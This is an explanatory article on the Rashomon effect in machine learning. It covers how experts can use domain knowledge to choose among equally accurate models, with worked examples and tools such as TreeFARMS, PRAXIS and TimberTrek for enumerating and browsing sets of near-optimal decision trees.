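# Choosing among equally accurate models with domain knowledge and human input

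## Why accuracy leaves the choice open and what an expert can add

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that estimates the outcome of a new case from facts about it. Banks use such models to estimate who will default on a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will get worse. Developers usually try many candidate models and keep the one with the best score. But on many datasets, a large number of very different models score about equally well. These models use different facts, make different predictions for particular people, and fail in different circumstances. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of the same killing.

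When several models are equally accurate, something other than accuracy determines which one is used, even if it is only which one the software happened to return. An obvious alternative is to have experts in the field use their knowledge to choose. Since 2022, algorithms have been able to find all the accurate models of certain simple types, or a good approximation of that set, so choosing among such models has become a practical problem.

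### What counts as equally good

A *model class* is the family of models under consideration, such as all decision trees (flowcharts of yes/no questions) up to a given depth. It can also be a mixture: *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) allows a class that holds linear functions, polynomials and step functions side by side. The *loss* $L(f)$ measures how badly a model $f$ does on the data, for instance the share of cases it gets wrong. Write $f^*$ for the model with the lowest loss in the class $\mathcal{F}$. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose loss lies within a stated *tolerance* $\epsilon$ of that best loss. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write it as

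$$R = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \}.$$

The tolerance can also be a proportion of the best loss, in which case the condition becomes

$$L(f) \le (1+\epsilon)\,L(f^*).$$

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, use this multiplicative form. The two are easy to confuse and give very different sets. If the best model gets 5.1% of cases wrong, an additive tolerance of two percentage points admits models with up to 7.1% errors, while a multiplicative tolerance of 2% stops at about 5.2%. (The yardstick need not be the best model, either. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures from any chosen reference model, and also considers a plain ceiling on the loss.)

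"Equally accurate" is a slightly loose description of the members of the set. They have nearly equal values of the quantity that the algorithm minimises on the training data, which often includes more than errors. Xin and colleagues add to the error rate a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf of the tree, a leaf being an end point of the flowchart. Take $\lambda = 0.01$, and suppose the best tree has four leaves and gets 28% of cases wrong. Its objective is 0.28 + 0.04 = 0.32. A tree with eight leaves and 24.5% errors has an objective of 0.245 + 0.08 = 0.325, which is within 2% of the first. Both belong to the set, although the larger tree's error rate on the training data is 3.5 percentage points lower. The penalty exists because a larger tree can fit chance patterns in the sample, and its advantage may disappear on new cases.

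In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues advise keeping the tolerance small enough that the extra loss has little practical significance, for example well below the gap between training and test error, but otherwise as large as possible, because a larger set offers more choice. However, *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves, for small tolerances and under its own assumptions, that as the dataset grows, the average model in the set is worse than the best model by almost the full tolerance. Roughly speaking, this is because models slightly worse than the best one far outnumber those that match it. Someone who picks from a set with a two-point tolerance without checking each model's loss should therefore expect a model nearly two points worse than the best.

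### The effect in credit data

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the effect on a dataset that the credit-scoring company FICO supplied for a 2018 competition. The task is to predict which borrowers will default from 23 features of their credit history. The researchers compared seven types of model. The seven include random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees; support vector machines (SVMs), which draw a boundary between the two classes; logistic regression, which adds up weighted features; and the two-layer additive risk model, which builds several small scores and combines them. For four of the seven, the researchers also report how much each model relies on three features. They measured this by shuffling a feature's values among the borrowers and recording the factor by which the loss grew, so 1.18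 means 18% more loss and 1.00 means no change.

| Model | Test accuracy | Reliance on external risk estimate | Reliance on credit enquiries in last six months | Reliance on share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| SVM (curved boundary) | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
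| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | not given | not given | not given |
| SVM (straight boundary) | 72.0% | not given | not given | not given |
| Random forest | 69.7% | not given | not given | not given |

Six of the seven models score within two points of the top, and each score has a margin of about two points over ten test folds, so the ranking means little. Only the random forest is clearly less accurate. The models do differ in which features they rely on. Logistic regression loses 23% when the values for the share of revolving credit are scrambled, while the additive model, which is at least as accurate, loses nothing. Boosted trees rely on the external risk estimate, which logistic regression barely uses. The standard errors on these figures are 0.02 or less, so chance differences between training samples do not explain the pattern.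 Presumably the features overlap, and a model can get much the same information from one or from another. An analyst who trained only one of these models could easily mistake its "important" features for a fact about borrowers, when they describe only that model.

Some of the good models are also small. A single decision tree with seven leaves reaches about 72% on the same data, and an additive model with 11 features reaches 72.3%. Their small size matters because experts can object to a model's reasoning only if they can follow it.

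Rudin and colleagues attribute the effect largely to noise in the outcomes. Whether someone defaults depends on much that no credit file contains, so beyond some point a more complex model fits only chance variation, and many kinds of model reach about the same maximum accuracy. But when a complicated rule determines the labels without noise, the Rashomon set can be tiny. The 2021 survey describes an easy check, taken from earlier work, which is to run several unrelated algorithms. If they perform similarly, a large set is more likely.

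### A worked example with two rules

The choice between models can matter even when their scores are close. In a constructed example, a clinic has two yes/no features for each of 1,000 past patients. Feature A records whether a scan shows a lesion, and feature B whether the staff flagged the file for follow-up. Rule A predicts disease whenever feature A is "yes", and rule B does the same with feature B.

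The features agree for 980 patients. There the two rules make identical predictions, and both are wrong 50 times. For the other 20 patients the features disagree, and the true diagnosis follows A in 19 cases and B in one. Rule A is therefore right for 930 + 19 = 949 patients, or 94.9%, and rule B for 930 + 1 = 931, or 93.1%. With an additive tolerance of two points, both rules are in the Rashomon set. (With a multiplicative tolerance, $\epsilon$ would have to be about 0.35 to admit rule B, since 6.9% errors is 1.35 times 5.1%.)

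Now the clinic sends its model to a hospital where staff flag files by other criteria, and the features disagree for 40% of patients. Suppose that each rule stays as reliable as before within the two groups, so that only the mix of patients changes. If $d$ is the share of patients for whom the features disagree, then

$$\text{accuracy of A} = (1-d)\tfrac{930}{980} + d\cdot\tfrac{19}{20}, \qquad \text{accuracy of B} = (1-d)\tfrac{930}{980} + d\cdot\tfrac{1}{20}.$$

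At the new hospital, where $d = 0.4$, rule A stays about 94.9% accurate and rule B drops to about 59%. The gap between them is always $0.9d$, which is 1.8 percentage points at the old clinic and 36 at the new hospital.

The formula also shows that only large shifts are a concern. At $d = 0.03$, the gap is 2.7 points, hardly more than before. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves more generally that after a small shift in the mix of cases, models that were near the best remain near the best, within a slightly looser tolerance.

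Breiman suggested averaging the competing models, but that helps only partly here. When the two rules disagree, their average is a tie, which is settled by a coin toss. At $d = 0.4$ the combination gets about 77% right, which is better than B but much worse than A. D'Amour (2021) argues more generally in *Revisiting Rashomon* that averaging contradictory causal models that fit the data equally well rarely gives the right answer.

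### Why a held-out test does not reveal the difference

The standard safeguard is held-out data, which are cases from the same source that the analyst keeps out of training and uses only for testing. But two rules cannot differ in accuracy by more than the share of cases on which they give different answers, and at the old clinic that share is 2%. A bigger test set from the same clinic would measure the 1.8-point gap more precisely but still would not reveal the 36 points. A small test set might not even show the 1.8-point gap. Among 100 test patients, the expected number of disagreements is two, and there is a 13% chance of none.

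In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models with equivalent held-out performance. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and case counts determine only this rate. The pairs $\beta = 0.3, D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7, D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the early counts equally well. But under the standard equations, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% for the first pair and under 5% for the second. Epidemiologists use studies of how long patients shed virus to narrow down $D$, and data on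 social contacts to narrow down $\beta$.

The same team then looked for the problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed (the arbitrary number that starts off the training). On ordinary test images, the copies had a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on pixelated ones. In a genetics experiment, the team used British data to build 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that performed similarly on British test data. Their performance varied far more on people of other backgrounds, and the correlation between the predictors' rankings on the two groups was only 0.135.

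These experiments date from 2020 and used the networks of that time, but the problem persists. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that among nearly equal models the validation score poorly predicts the test score, so picking the top scorer amounts to an arbitrary choice. A *stress test*, which evaluates models on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour, can separate them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest such test that decides between two candidates, but someone still has to know which behaviour is worth probing.

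D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a worse situation, in which the wrong model fits the training data better than the right one. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so the most accurate model on that data had to use it, but it would be missing in practice. The same would happen in the clinic example if the flag, rather than the scan, were right about the 20 disputed patients. Rule B would then score 1.8 points higher, and the tolerance would serve a different purpose, which is to let an expert choose rule A anyway with a known loss of accuracy.

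### What an expert may know

Rudin and colleagues (2024) point out that under textbook conditions, the choice among equally accurate models would not matter. If the training data have no faults and future cases come from the same distribution, then in theory models of equal complexity should do equally well on new cases. The argument for consulting an expert to improve accuracy therefore depends on those conditions failing.

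An expert may know the direction of an effect, its plausible shape, or which features a model should not use. A loan officer, for example, expects that more missed payments should never lower the predicted risk, other things equal. Such a requirement is called a *monotonicity constraint*. A risk curve that jumps at one age and then drops back looks like an accident of the sample, unless the expert knows of a rule that takes effect at that age. Features that a model should not use include the ink around the lesions and the recorded time of day, which reflects ward routine more than physiology. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded time in their tests of kidney-injury predictors, the predictors' output changed.

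Causal knowledge adds more, because it helps an expert judge which patterns will survive a change in practice. Pneumonia patients with asthma can die less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals treat them more intensively, and a doctor knows that this lower death rate is no reason to send them home. In the clinic example, the 1,000 records don't show that rule A will keep its 19-to-1 advantage elsewhere. If the diagnosis followed the flags at the new hospital, rule A would be the wrong choice. The case for rule A rests on a belief about how lesions, flags and disease cause one another.

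Some requirements express values rather than claims about the world. A bank may refuse to let a model use a borrower's sex, or may prefer the model whose refusal rates differ least between groups. Data cannot refute such a requirement, though they can show how much accuracy is lost by meeting it. Data can, however, be evidence against an expert's other claims. If every model that assumes the direction of effect an expert expects predicts much worse, the expert may be wrong about the direction.

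### Three ways to put the knowledge to use

The oldest route is to constrain the training. In the general form that Rudin and colleagues give in their 2021 survey, the algorithm solves

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{Penalty}(f) \quad \text{subject to } \text{Constraint}(f),$$

where the $z_i$ are the $n$ training cases. The constraint is absolute; the penalty is a preference, and $C$ sets how much accuracy the analyst will trade for it. Monotonicity, a small number of features and the laws of physics can all go in here. For the clinic it would be enough to delete the flag before training. The method also reaches well beyond small tables of data: *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) fixes a library of concepts before training begins and forces each trained language model to compute its output through them. The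 drawback is that the expert has to state the requirement in advance, and in a form that the algorithm can handle.

Experts can also give their input after training instead of before it, by looking through a set of good models that the algorithm has produced, perhaps in a display such as TimberTrek, which was built for browsing decision trees. *Position* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) recommends contrasting such models to find the situations in which they behave differently, and then choosing on grounds such as robustness, fit with domain knowledge or less discrimination. An expert who sees the models can recognise a flaw they would never have thought to rule out beforehand. They can also discover an *infeasible requirement*, one that no model in the set satisfies. Constrained training may still return a model in that case, and the analyst has to compare its loss with the best loss to notice the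 problem. However, *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) warns that the freedom to choose also allows "x-hacking", in which users pick whichever model supports the story they wanted to tell.

The remaining option is to edit a finished model. This works best with a *generalized additive model* (GAM), which adds up one contribution per feature. Each contribution is a curve called a *shape function*, and an expert can redraw part of it by hand with the tool GAM Changer. The expert can choose exactly where to make the change, and it takes effect immediately. However, the edited model may no longer belong to the Rashomon set, so someone has to recompute its loss to check.

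### The interaction bottleneck

Constrained training slows the exchange between an expert and an analyst. The algorithm returns one model, and the expert objects that risk should not fall as debt rises. The analyst rewrites the optimisation problem and trains a new model, in which the expert spots something else. Rudin and colleagues (2024) say that in their experience users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they see, because they can see what is wrong with it. Each piece of feedback requires another round of training, and often a new formulation of the problem. Rudin and colleagues call the resulting delay the *interaction bottleneck*.

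Rudin and colleagues propose finding all the good models in a simple class at the start and storing them for an expert to filter later. Checking a new requirement then takes one pass through the list, with no retraining. If two requirements conflict, the expert can weigh them by looking at the models that come closest to meeting both. Finding the whole set takes much more computation than finding one best model, but they report that it still takes only minutes on most reasonably sized problems for decision trees, sparse generalized additive models and the small point-scoring systems common in medicine.

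The proposal has limits that depend on the model class. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that complete enumeration is feasible for discrete classes such as sparse trees and rule sets but intractable in general; elsewhere, researchers search the set for a model with a particular property, which they must specify first. Even a set that fits in memory may be too much for a person to take in. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) notes that good GAMs can use so many different combinations of features that it is unclear how a human would comprehend them. For neural networks, the exact set cannot be computed in practice, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses an "empirical" Rashomon set, the near-best members of a pool of networks that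 the researchers trained. If no network in such a pool meets an expert's requirement, a larger pool might still contain one that does.

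## Filtering and browsing a full list of decision trees

Decision trees were the first model class for which storing every good model became practical. TreeFARMS, the algorithm that Xin and colleagues published in 2022, takes a table of yes/no features, a penalty $\lambda$ per leaf and a tolerance $\epsilon$. It returns the complete Rashomon set and stores it for later filtering. (An analyst first has to turn each numeric feature into yes/no questions, such as "more than three prior convictions?".)

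### Producing the list

With 20 yes/no features, there are about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees of depth four, a figure that *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work. No computer can check them one at a time, so TreeFARMS first finds the best tree's objective and multiplies it by $1+\epsilon$ to set a ceiling. It then grows trees from the top down and calculates the lowest objective that each unfinished tree could still reach. This minimum is the sum of the errors in the finished leaves, the penalty for the leaves so far, and the errors that no tree can avoid because some cases have identical features but different outcomes. If the minimum exceeds the ceiling, the algorithm discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it. The remaining trees take up little memory because subtrees with the same objective share an entry.

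On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about $10^8$ trees in 46 seconds at a tolerance of 10%. Xin and colleagues compared it with more familiar ways of generating varied trees. A Bayesian sampling method produced 488 distinct trees in the same time, and methods that retrain a tree on many random subsets of the data produced about 20,000. Most of the trees from all these methods lay outside the Rashomon set. Researchers could not measure how much these methods missed until they had the full list.

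The full set can also be too large to store. COMPAS is a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, which researchers use to predict who will reoffend within two years. With a small leaf penalty and a tolerance of 15%, it has about $10^{12}$ near-optimal trees. TreeFARMS can sample trees uniformly at random from a set this large.

### Looping over the list

Rudin and colleagues point out that a simple loop over the stored trees solves any constrained version of the original problem. The program checks each tree against the requirement, keeps those that meet it, and sorts them by loss so that the best comes first. The requirement can involve anything a program can compute from a tree and some data, such as which features the tree uses, how many cases its smallest leaf holds, or how its error rates differ between women and men.

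The loop can even replace the loss itself. Suppose an expert objects that the error rate hides missed cases of a rare disease, and prefers the balanced error, which is the average of the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). If $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the shares of positive and negative cases and $q_{\max}$ is the larger of the two, then

$$q^-\,\text{FPR} + q^+\,\text{FNR} \;\le\; 2q_{\max}\cdot\frac{\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}}{2}.$$

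The ordinary error is therefore at most $2q_{\max}$ times the balanced error. With 70% negative cases, the factor is 1.4, so a list with a ceiling of $1.4\delta$ on the ordinary objective contains every tree whose balanced objective is at most $\delta$. Xin and colleagues report one dataset where the tree with the best ordinary objective was a single leaf that gave everyone the same prediction, while the tree with the best balanced objective had six leaves.

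A similar guarantee helps an expert who distrusts some of the records, say those from a ward with a faulty instrument. If $|K|$ of the $n$ records are suspect, the tree that would be best without them is already in the list whenever

$$\epsilon \;\ge\; \frac{2|K|}{n \cdot \text{Obj}(t^*)},$$

where $\text{Obj}(t^*)$ is the objective of the best tree on all the records. For 1% of the records and a best objective of 0.32, this comes to 6.25%. The analyst only has to recompute each tree's loss on the remaining records. The guarantee holds whichever 1% the expert rejects.

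### Testing a tree for monotonicity

Anyone can see from a tree's questions whether it uses age. It is harder to check whether the tree satisfies a monotonicity constraint, because the effect of a feature can depend on the branch. *Classification Trees for Problems with Monotonicity Constraints* (Potharst and Feelders, 2002), which surveys methods for meeting such constraints, notes that the classic tree algorithms, CART and C4.5, generally do not produce monotone trees, even when the data are completely monotone.

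The following procedure tests whether a tree's prediction can ever fall as one chosen feature rises.

1. Write each leaf as a set of ranges, one per feature. A feature that the path to the leaf never mentions has an unlimited range.
2. Take two leaves and compare their ranges on every feature except the chosen one. If the ranges fail to overlap on any of these features, no two cases that differ only in the chosen feature can reach the two leaves, and the pair passes.
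3. If they all overlap, check whether the second leaf admits a higher value of the chosen feature than some value the first leaf admits.
4. If it does, compare the predictions. A lower prediction in the second leaf is a violation.
5. Repeat for all pairs, in both orders.

The test is exact. If a pair of leaves fails, one can pick values from the overlapping ranges to build two cases that differ only in the chosen feature, where the case with the higher value gets the lower prediction. Conversely, if two such cases exist, the leaves they reach are a failing pair.

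In a hypothetical decision tree for loan applications, the first question is whether the borrower has missed two or more payments. For borrowers who have not, the second question is whether they use over half of their available credit. For those who have, the second question is whether the account is more than five years old.

| Leaf | Missed payments | Credit in use | Age of account | Defaulted in the data | Prediction |
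|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 1 | over half | any | 60% | default |
| B | 0 or 1 | half or less | any | 10% | repay |
| C | 2 or more | any | over five years | 35% | repay |
| D | 2 or more | any | five years or less | 70% | default |

The loan officer requires that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk. Leaves A and B conflict on credit in use, and C and D conflict on the age of the account, so neither pair needs a comparison. The predicted risk stays the same or rises from B to C, from B to D and from A to D, but it falls from A to C. For a borrower with an old account who uses most of their credit, the tree predicts "default" after one missed payment but "repay" after two. Someone reading the tree from top to bottom could easily miss this problem because the two leaves are in different branches and each question looks sensible.

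Merging C and D gives a three-leaf tree that predicts default for everyone with two or more missed payments. This tree passes the test. If leaf C held 5% of the borrowers, the merger adds $0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.015$ to the error rate and removes one leaf penalty of 0.01, so the objective rises by 0.005. If the first tree is the best one and has an objective of 0.32, the repaired tree is within 2% of it and was already in the list.

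But if the bank uses a leaf's default rate as a risk score, the merged tree can still fail the requirement. For example, the estimated risk might drop from 60% in leaf A to 55% in the merged leaf. An expert has to say which version of the requirement they mean. With small leaves, a five-point drop may also be due to chance.

TreeFARMS treats "more than one prior conviction" and "more than three prior convictions" as separate yes/no features, so the program that runs the test must combine them into one range before it compares leaves. Otherwise it will include impossible cases, such as people who have more than three convictions but not more than one. The test can also flag a combination that is logically possible but never occurs, which an expert may choose to ignore. The test takes little computation, since a tree with eight leaves has only 28 pairs of leaves to compare.

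### What an empty result proves

Sometimes no tree passes the filter. If the list is complete, this proves that no tree in this model class meets the requirement within the tolerance. Meeting the requirement would then worsen the objective by more than the tolerance. For example, if the best objective is 0.32 and the tolerance is 5%, any tree that meets the requirement has an objective above 0.336.

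The proof covers only the trees the algorithm was allowed to build. A tree that splits on "more than five prior convictions" is missing if the analyst supplied only a cut point at three. The leaf penalty also excludes some trees. Suppose the best tree has four leaves and 28% errors, and a tree with 12 leaves meets the requirement with 22% errors. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the larger tree's objective is 0.34, which is above the cutoff even though the tree makes fewer training errors. An additive model might also meet the expert's requirement. So before giving up on a requirement, an analyst can raise the tolerance, lower the penalty, add cut points or try another class of model.

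The expert may be right even if no tree passes the filter. In the pneumonia example, every accurate tree might give asthma patients a lower risk because the records reflect their more intensive treatment. The doctor's requirement would then be correct, even though no tree in the list met it.

One might worry that the result depends on a few odd records. A second theorem by Xin and colleagues puts a limit on this. If $\epsilon'$ is the tolerance on the reduced dataset, every tree in the reduced dataset's Rashomon set also belongs to the full one as long as

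$$\epsilon \;\ge\; \epsilon' + \frac{(2+\epsilon')\,|K|}{n \cdot \text{Obj}(t^*)}.$$

With 1% of the records removed, $\epsilon' = 0.05$ and a best objective of 0.32, the right-hand side is about 0.114. So if no tree within 11.4% of the best has the required structure, discarding 1% of the records, whichever they are, would not produce one within 5%.

None of this applies to a random sample of the trees. If a share $p$ of the full set meets the requirement, a sample of $N$ trees has probability $(1-p)^N$ of containing none that do. For $p = 2.4\%$ and 200 trees, this probability is below 1%. But if only ten trees out of $10^{12}$ qualify, even a sample of a million will almost certainly contain none.

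### Faster lists with possible gaps

TreeFARMS runs out of memory on many datasets of ordinary size. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) introduced a second exact algorithm, which can also evaluate additional objectives quickly after it has computed the set. PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, runs faster but doesn't guarantee a complete set. For each possible question, it quickly builds a decent tree on each side and adds the two trees' objective values. If the sum is over the ceiling, PRAXIS drops the question.

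The table gives time and peak memory for some of the datasets in their comparison, with trees up to depth five and a tolerance of 3%. "Not finished" means the run exceeded 90 hours or 200 GB of memory.

| Dataset | Cases | Yes/no features | PRAXIS | TreeFARMS | SORTeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s, 0.13 GB | 65 s, 3.7 GB | 7 s, 0.16 GB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 s, 0.29 GB | 553 s, 28 GB | 683 s, 1.1 GB |
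| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 s, 0.25 GB | not finished | 18 h, 14 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s, 0.28 GB | not finished | 34 h, 22 GB |
| Madeline | 3,140 | 451 | 50 min, 29 GB | not finished | not finished |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min, 22 GB | not finished | not finished |

The number of features affects running time more than the number of cases does. The exact algorithm took 34 hours on Churn, which has only 5,000 cases. An expert and an analyst working together can add a feature or a cut point and look again in the same meeting if a run takes 35 seconds, but not if it takes 34 hours.

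PRAXIS returns only trees within the ceiling the user sets, but it can miss some trees that qualify. Suppose the ceiling is 100, counting errors and leaf penalties together. For one question, the quick trees score 60 on the left and 45 on the right, so PRAXIS drops the question because the total is 105. The best possible trees might have scored 55 and 42, for a total of 97, which is within the ceiling. Heile and colleagues measured the *recall*, the share of the true Rashomon set that PRAXIS found, on 22 datasets where an exact algorithm could supply the full set. At the larger of two leaf penalties, the average recall was 1.000 on all but two datasets, and at least 0.994 on those. At the smaller penalty, the lowest average was 0.984.

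These figures are very good, and for most purposes a missing 1% of trees hardly matters. But an empty result from PRAXIS is strong evidence, not proof, that a requirement is infeasible. Recall is an average over all the trees, and an expert may be asking for a rare kind. The missing trees may also have something in common, because if PRAXIS underrates an opening question, it can lose all the trees that begin with that question. Nobody has measured recall on Madeline or Higgs, where no exact algorithm finished.

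Heile and colleagues show how to recover the missing trees, at least in theory. If the quick trees are never more than 2% worse than the best ones at any branch, multiplying the ceiling by 1.02 is enough to recover them all. To get every tree within 3%, an analyst would run PRAXIS with a tolerance of about 5.1% and discard the trees beyond 3%. The 2% is not known in advance, so in practice the analyst could raise the ceiling, see whether any suitable tree turns up, and run an exact algorithm if the answer is important enough.

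RESPLIT, an earlier approximation method, does much worse on Churn and on Electricity, another large dataset. It returned no tree in the Rashomon set, while PRAXIS found over a million trees better than RESPLIT's best. If users searched RESPLIT's output on these datasets and found no tree that met the requirement, they could not conclude that the Rashomon set has none.

### Browsing with TimberTrek

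Experts need to see the trees to judge them on anything they cannot state as a filter, but nobody can read a thousand trees one by one. In *TIMBERTREK*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2022) built the first interactive display for browsing such large sets of trees. It runs in a web browser or in the notebooks where data scientists write code.

TimberTrek first breaks every tree into its decision paths. One path for COMPAS predicts that a person with no juvenile crimes and more than three prior crimes will reoffend. The software then merges paths that begin the same way into a *prefix tree*, much as a dictionary groups words by their first letters. It attaches each decision tree to the end of every path that the tree contains, so a tree with four leaves appears in four places.

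The main view shows this prefix tree as a set of rings. The innermost ring contains the first questions, the next ring contains the questions that follow, and so on. Segments with more trees beyond them are wider, and each segment's colour identifies its feature. If half of the innermost ring has one colour, that feature comes first in about half of the paths in the diagram. Clicking on a segment makes it the new centre and hides everything that doesn't follow from it. Pointing at the outer end of a path shows that tree as an ordinary flowchart.

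A search panel filters the trees by accuracy, number of cases in the smallest leaf, height and features used. Wang and colleagues describe no filter for monotonicity, so an analyst who wants one would have to run the test in code first and load the trees that pass. Users can open several trees side by side. They can also widen each branch in proportion to the cases that pass through it, which makes it easy to spot a rule that rests on a few people. They can bookmark a tree, write down why they chose it, and export the tree with the comment so that a later auditor can read the reason next to the model.

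Rudin and colleagues claim that people can easily explore hundreds of millions of models if the display organises them well. The two demonstrations of TimberTrek use far fewer, 1,365 and 911 trees.

### Two imagined users

Both demonstrations are hypothetical scenarios in which Wang and colleagues used real datasets but invented the users. They show what the tool can do, but they are not evidence that people choose better models with it.

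In the first example, a data scientist named Mei wants a model to inform bail decisions. She loads the 1,365 trees for COMPAS whose loss is within 5% of the best. More than half of them begin with a question about prior crimes, and when she searches for trees that never use prior crimes, she finds none. She then excludes every tree with a question about age or sex. This leaves 33, and she picks one that is accurate and short enough to memorise.

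The 33 trees are 2.4% of the set, so an algorithm that returned a single tree would probably have returned one that uses age or sex. Mei might then have concluded that an accurate model needs those features. The search for trees without prior crimes found none, which shows only that trees in this class need that feature to be within the tolerance. It doesn't show, for instance, that prior crimes cause reoffending.

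Dropping age and sex does not remove their proxies. Older people have had more time to collect convictions, and a juvenile record may be more common among men, so a tree that doesn't use age or sex can still treat the groups very differently. Because the trees are stored, Mei could check this by computing each tree's error rates for each group, using age and sex only for the check. But the check would not be conclusive, because COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* warns that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. Any bias in the arrests would also affect the error rates.

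In the second scenario, Robaire, a developer, needs transparent models for car insurance quotes. His 911 trees predict whether a car is acceptable, with a median accuracy of 92% and a loss within 1.5% of the best. About half begin with the number of people the car can carry and the rest with its safety score. When he opens two copies of TimberTrek side by side, he sees that almost all the trees use both features in their first two levels and differ further down. He chooses two trees that use only these two features, to avoid overfitting and keep the model easy to explain.

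Robaire's discovery is also a warning about counting trees. Two trees that use the same two questions in a different order can make identical predictions for every car. A list of 911 trees may thus contain far fewer than 911 different rules, and an expert who compares flowcharts may spend time on differences that affect nobody. (Mei and Robaire are both developers, incidentally. Neither scenario puts a judge or an insurance assessor in front of the screen.)

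### Comparing scores instead of flowcharts

Unlike TimberTrek, *VAR* (Jin, 2025) ignores the structure of the trees and shows each tree as a dot in a scatter plot. The user chooses two measures for the axes and a third for the colour, such as training accuracy, test accuracy and the number of leaves. A second mode also colours the space between the dots by interpolation. The developers Jin interviewed wanted to know how trees from TreeFARMS perform on criteria that the training had not optimised, for example on cases with certain values missing.

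Jin tried VAR on credit data from FICO and on COMPAS. Some trees that did well in training did much worse on test data, and some with few leaves did about as well as larger ones. TimberTrek's rings would not show either pattern. The coloured background can mislead, however, because it suggests that performance varies smoothly between the dots, where there may be no trees.

Five experts compared VAR with their usual numerical methods and praised its speed and clarity. They complained most often about overlapping dots. Jin reports the experts' comments but no controlled comparison, so it is unknown whether they chose better trees with VAR.

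*Equally Good, Yet Different* describes ARSA ML, a dashboard for *AutoML* packages, which automatically train many kinds of model and usually recommend one. The dashboard keeps the trained models that score close to the best and shows how many there are, how often their predictions differ and how they rank the features. This pool contains only models the package trained, so its gaps are much larger than those of PRAXIS.

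The dashboard's designers were mainly concerned with x-hacking, the practice of choosing a model for the story it supports. To measure the opportunity for it, they calculate the share of near-best models that rank each feature among their top few, then subtract the largest share from 1. If the most widely shared feature is in the top few of only 40% of the models, the score is 0.6, and a user has considerable freedom to pick an explanation. Across 28 datasets, the score was mostly close to zero for the package AutoGluon at small tolerances, and clearly higher for its rival H2O. The comparison isn't entirely even, because memory problems forced the researchers to limit H2O to 20 models and because they computed some feature rankings differently for the two packages.

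A list of trees allows the same freedom. Mei could have browsed until she found a tree that suited her and then made up a reason, and TimberTrek would still have stored her comment. Writing down the requirement before opening the list, and reporting how many trees met it, makes this harder.

### Searching when no list exists

The recidivism study is an example of searching directly for a suitable model when a complete list can't be obtained. It concerns RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess an inmate's risk of returning to prison. The researchers collected records of about 17,500 releases and trained point-scoring systems, which multiply each of 43 features by a whole number and add the results.

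Prison staff expect progress in rehabilitation to lower the score. This requirement is much simpler to meet with a scoring system than with a tree. The researchers coded every feature so that a higher value means higher risk, and allowed only coefficients of zero or more. Raising a feature's value therefore never lowers the score, whatever the values of the other features, so no pairwise test is needed.

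They searched in two stages. An optimisation program first looked for the most accurate scoring system under the constraint. Starting from that model, it looked for others with nearly the same loss and smaller differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The first stage had four hours for each of ten random starting points. The second had two hours for each starting point at each of five tolerances, or another 100 hours in total. A new requirement would mean rerunning at least part of this search.

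The program never proved in the time allowed that it had found the best model. The tolerance is therefore measured from the best model found so far, and if a better one exists, some of the models counted as near-optimal are further from the optimum than they appear. For the same reason, when a search finds no suitable model, one may still exist unless the program proves otherwise.

Even so, the models were useful. On releases from 2019, the constrained scoring system had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on people who returned to prison and on those who did not) of 70.0%, compared with 55.3% for RisCanvi. CatBoost, a more complex method based on boosted trees, reached 70.7%, but it had the same monotonicity constraints, so the comparison doesn't show how the constraints affected accuracy.

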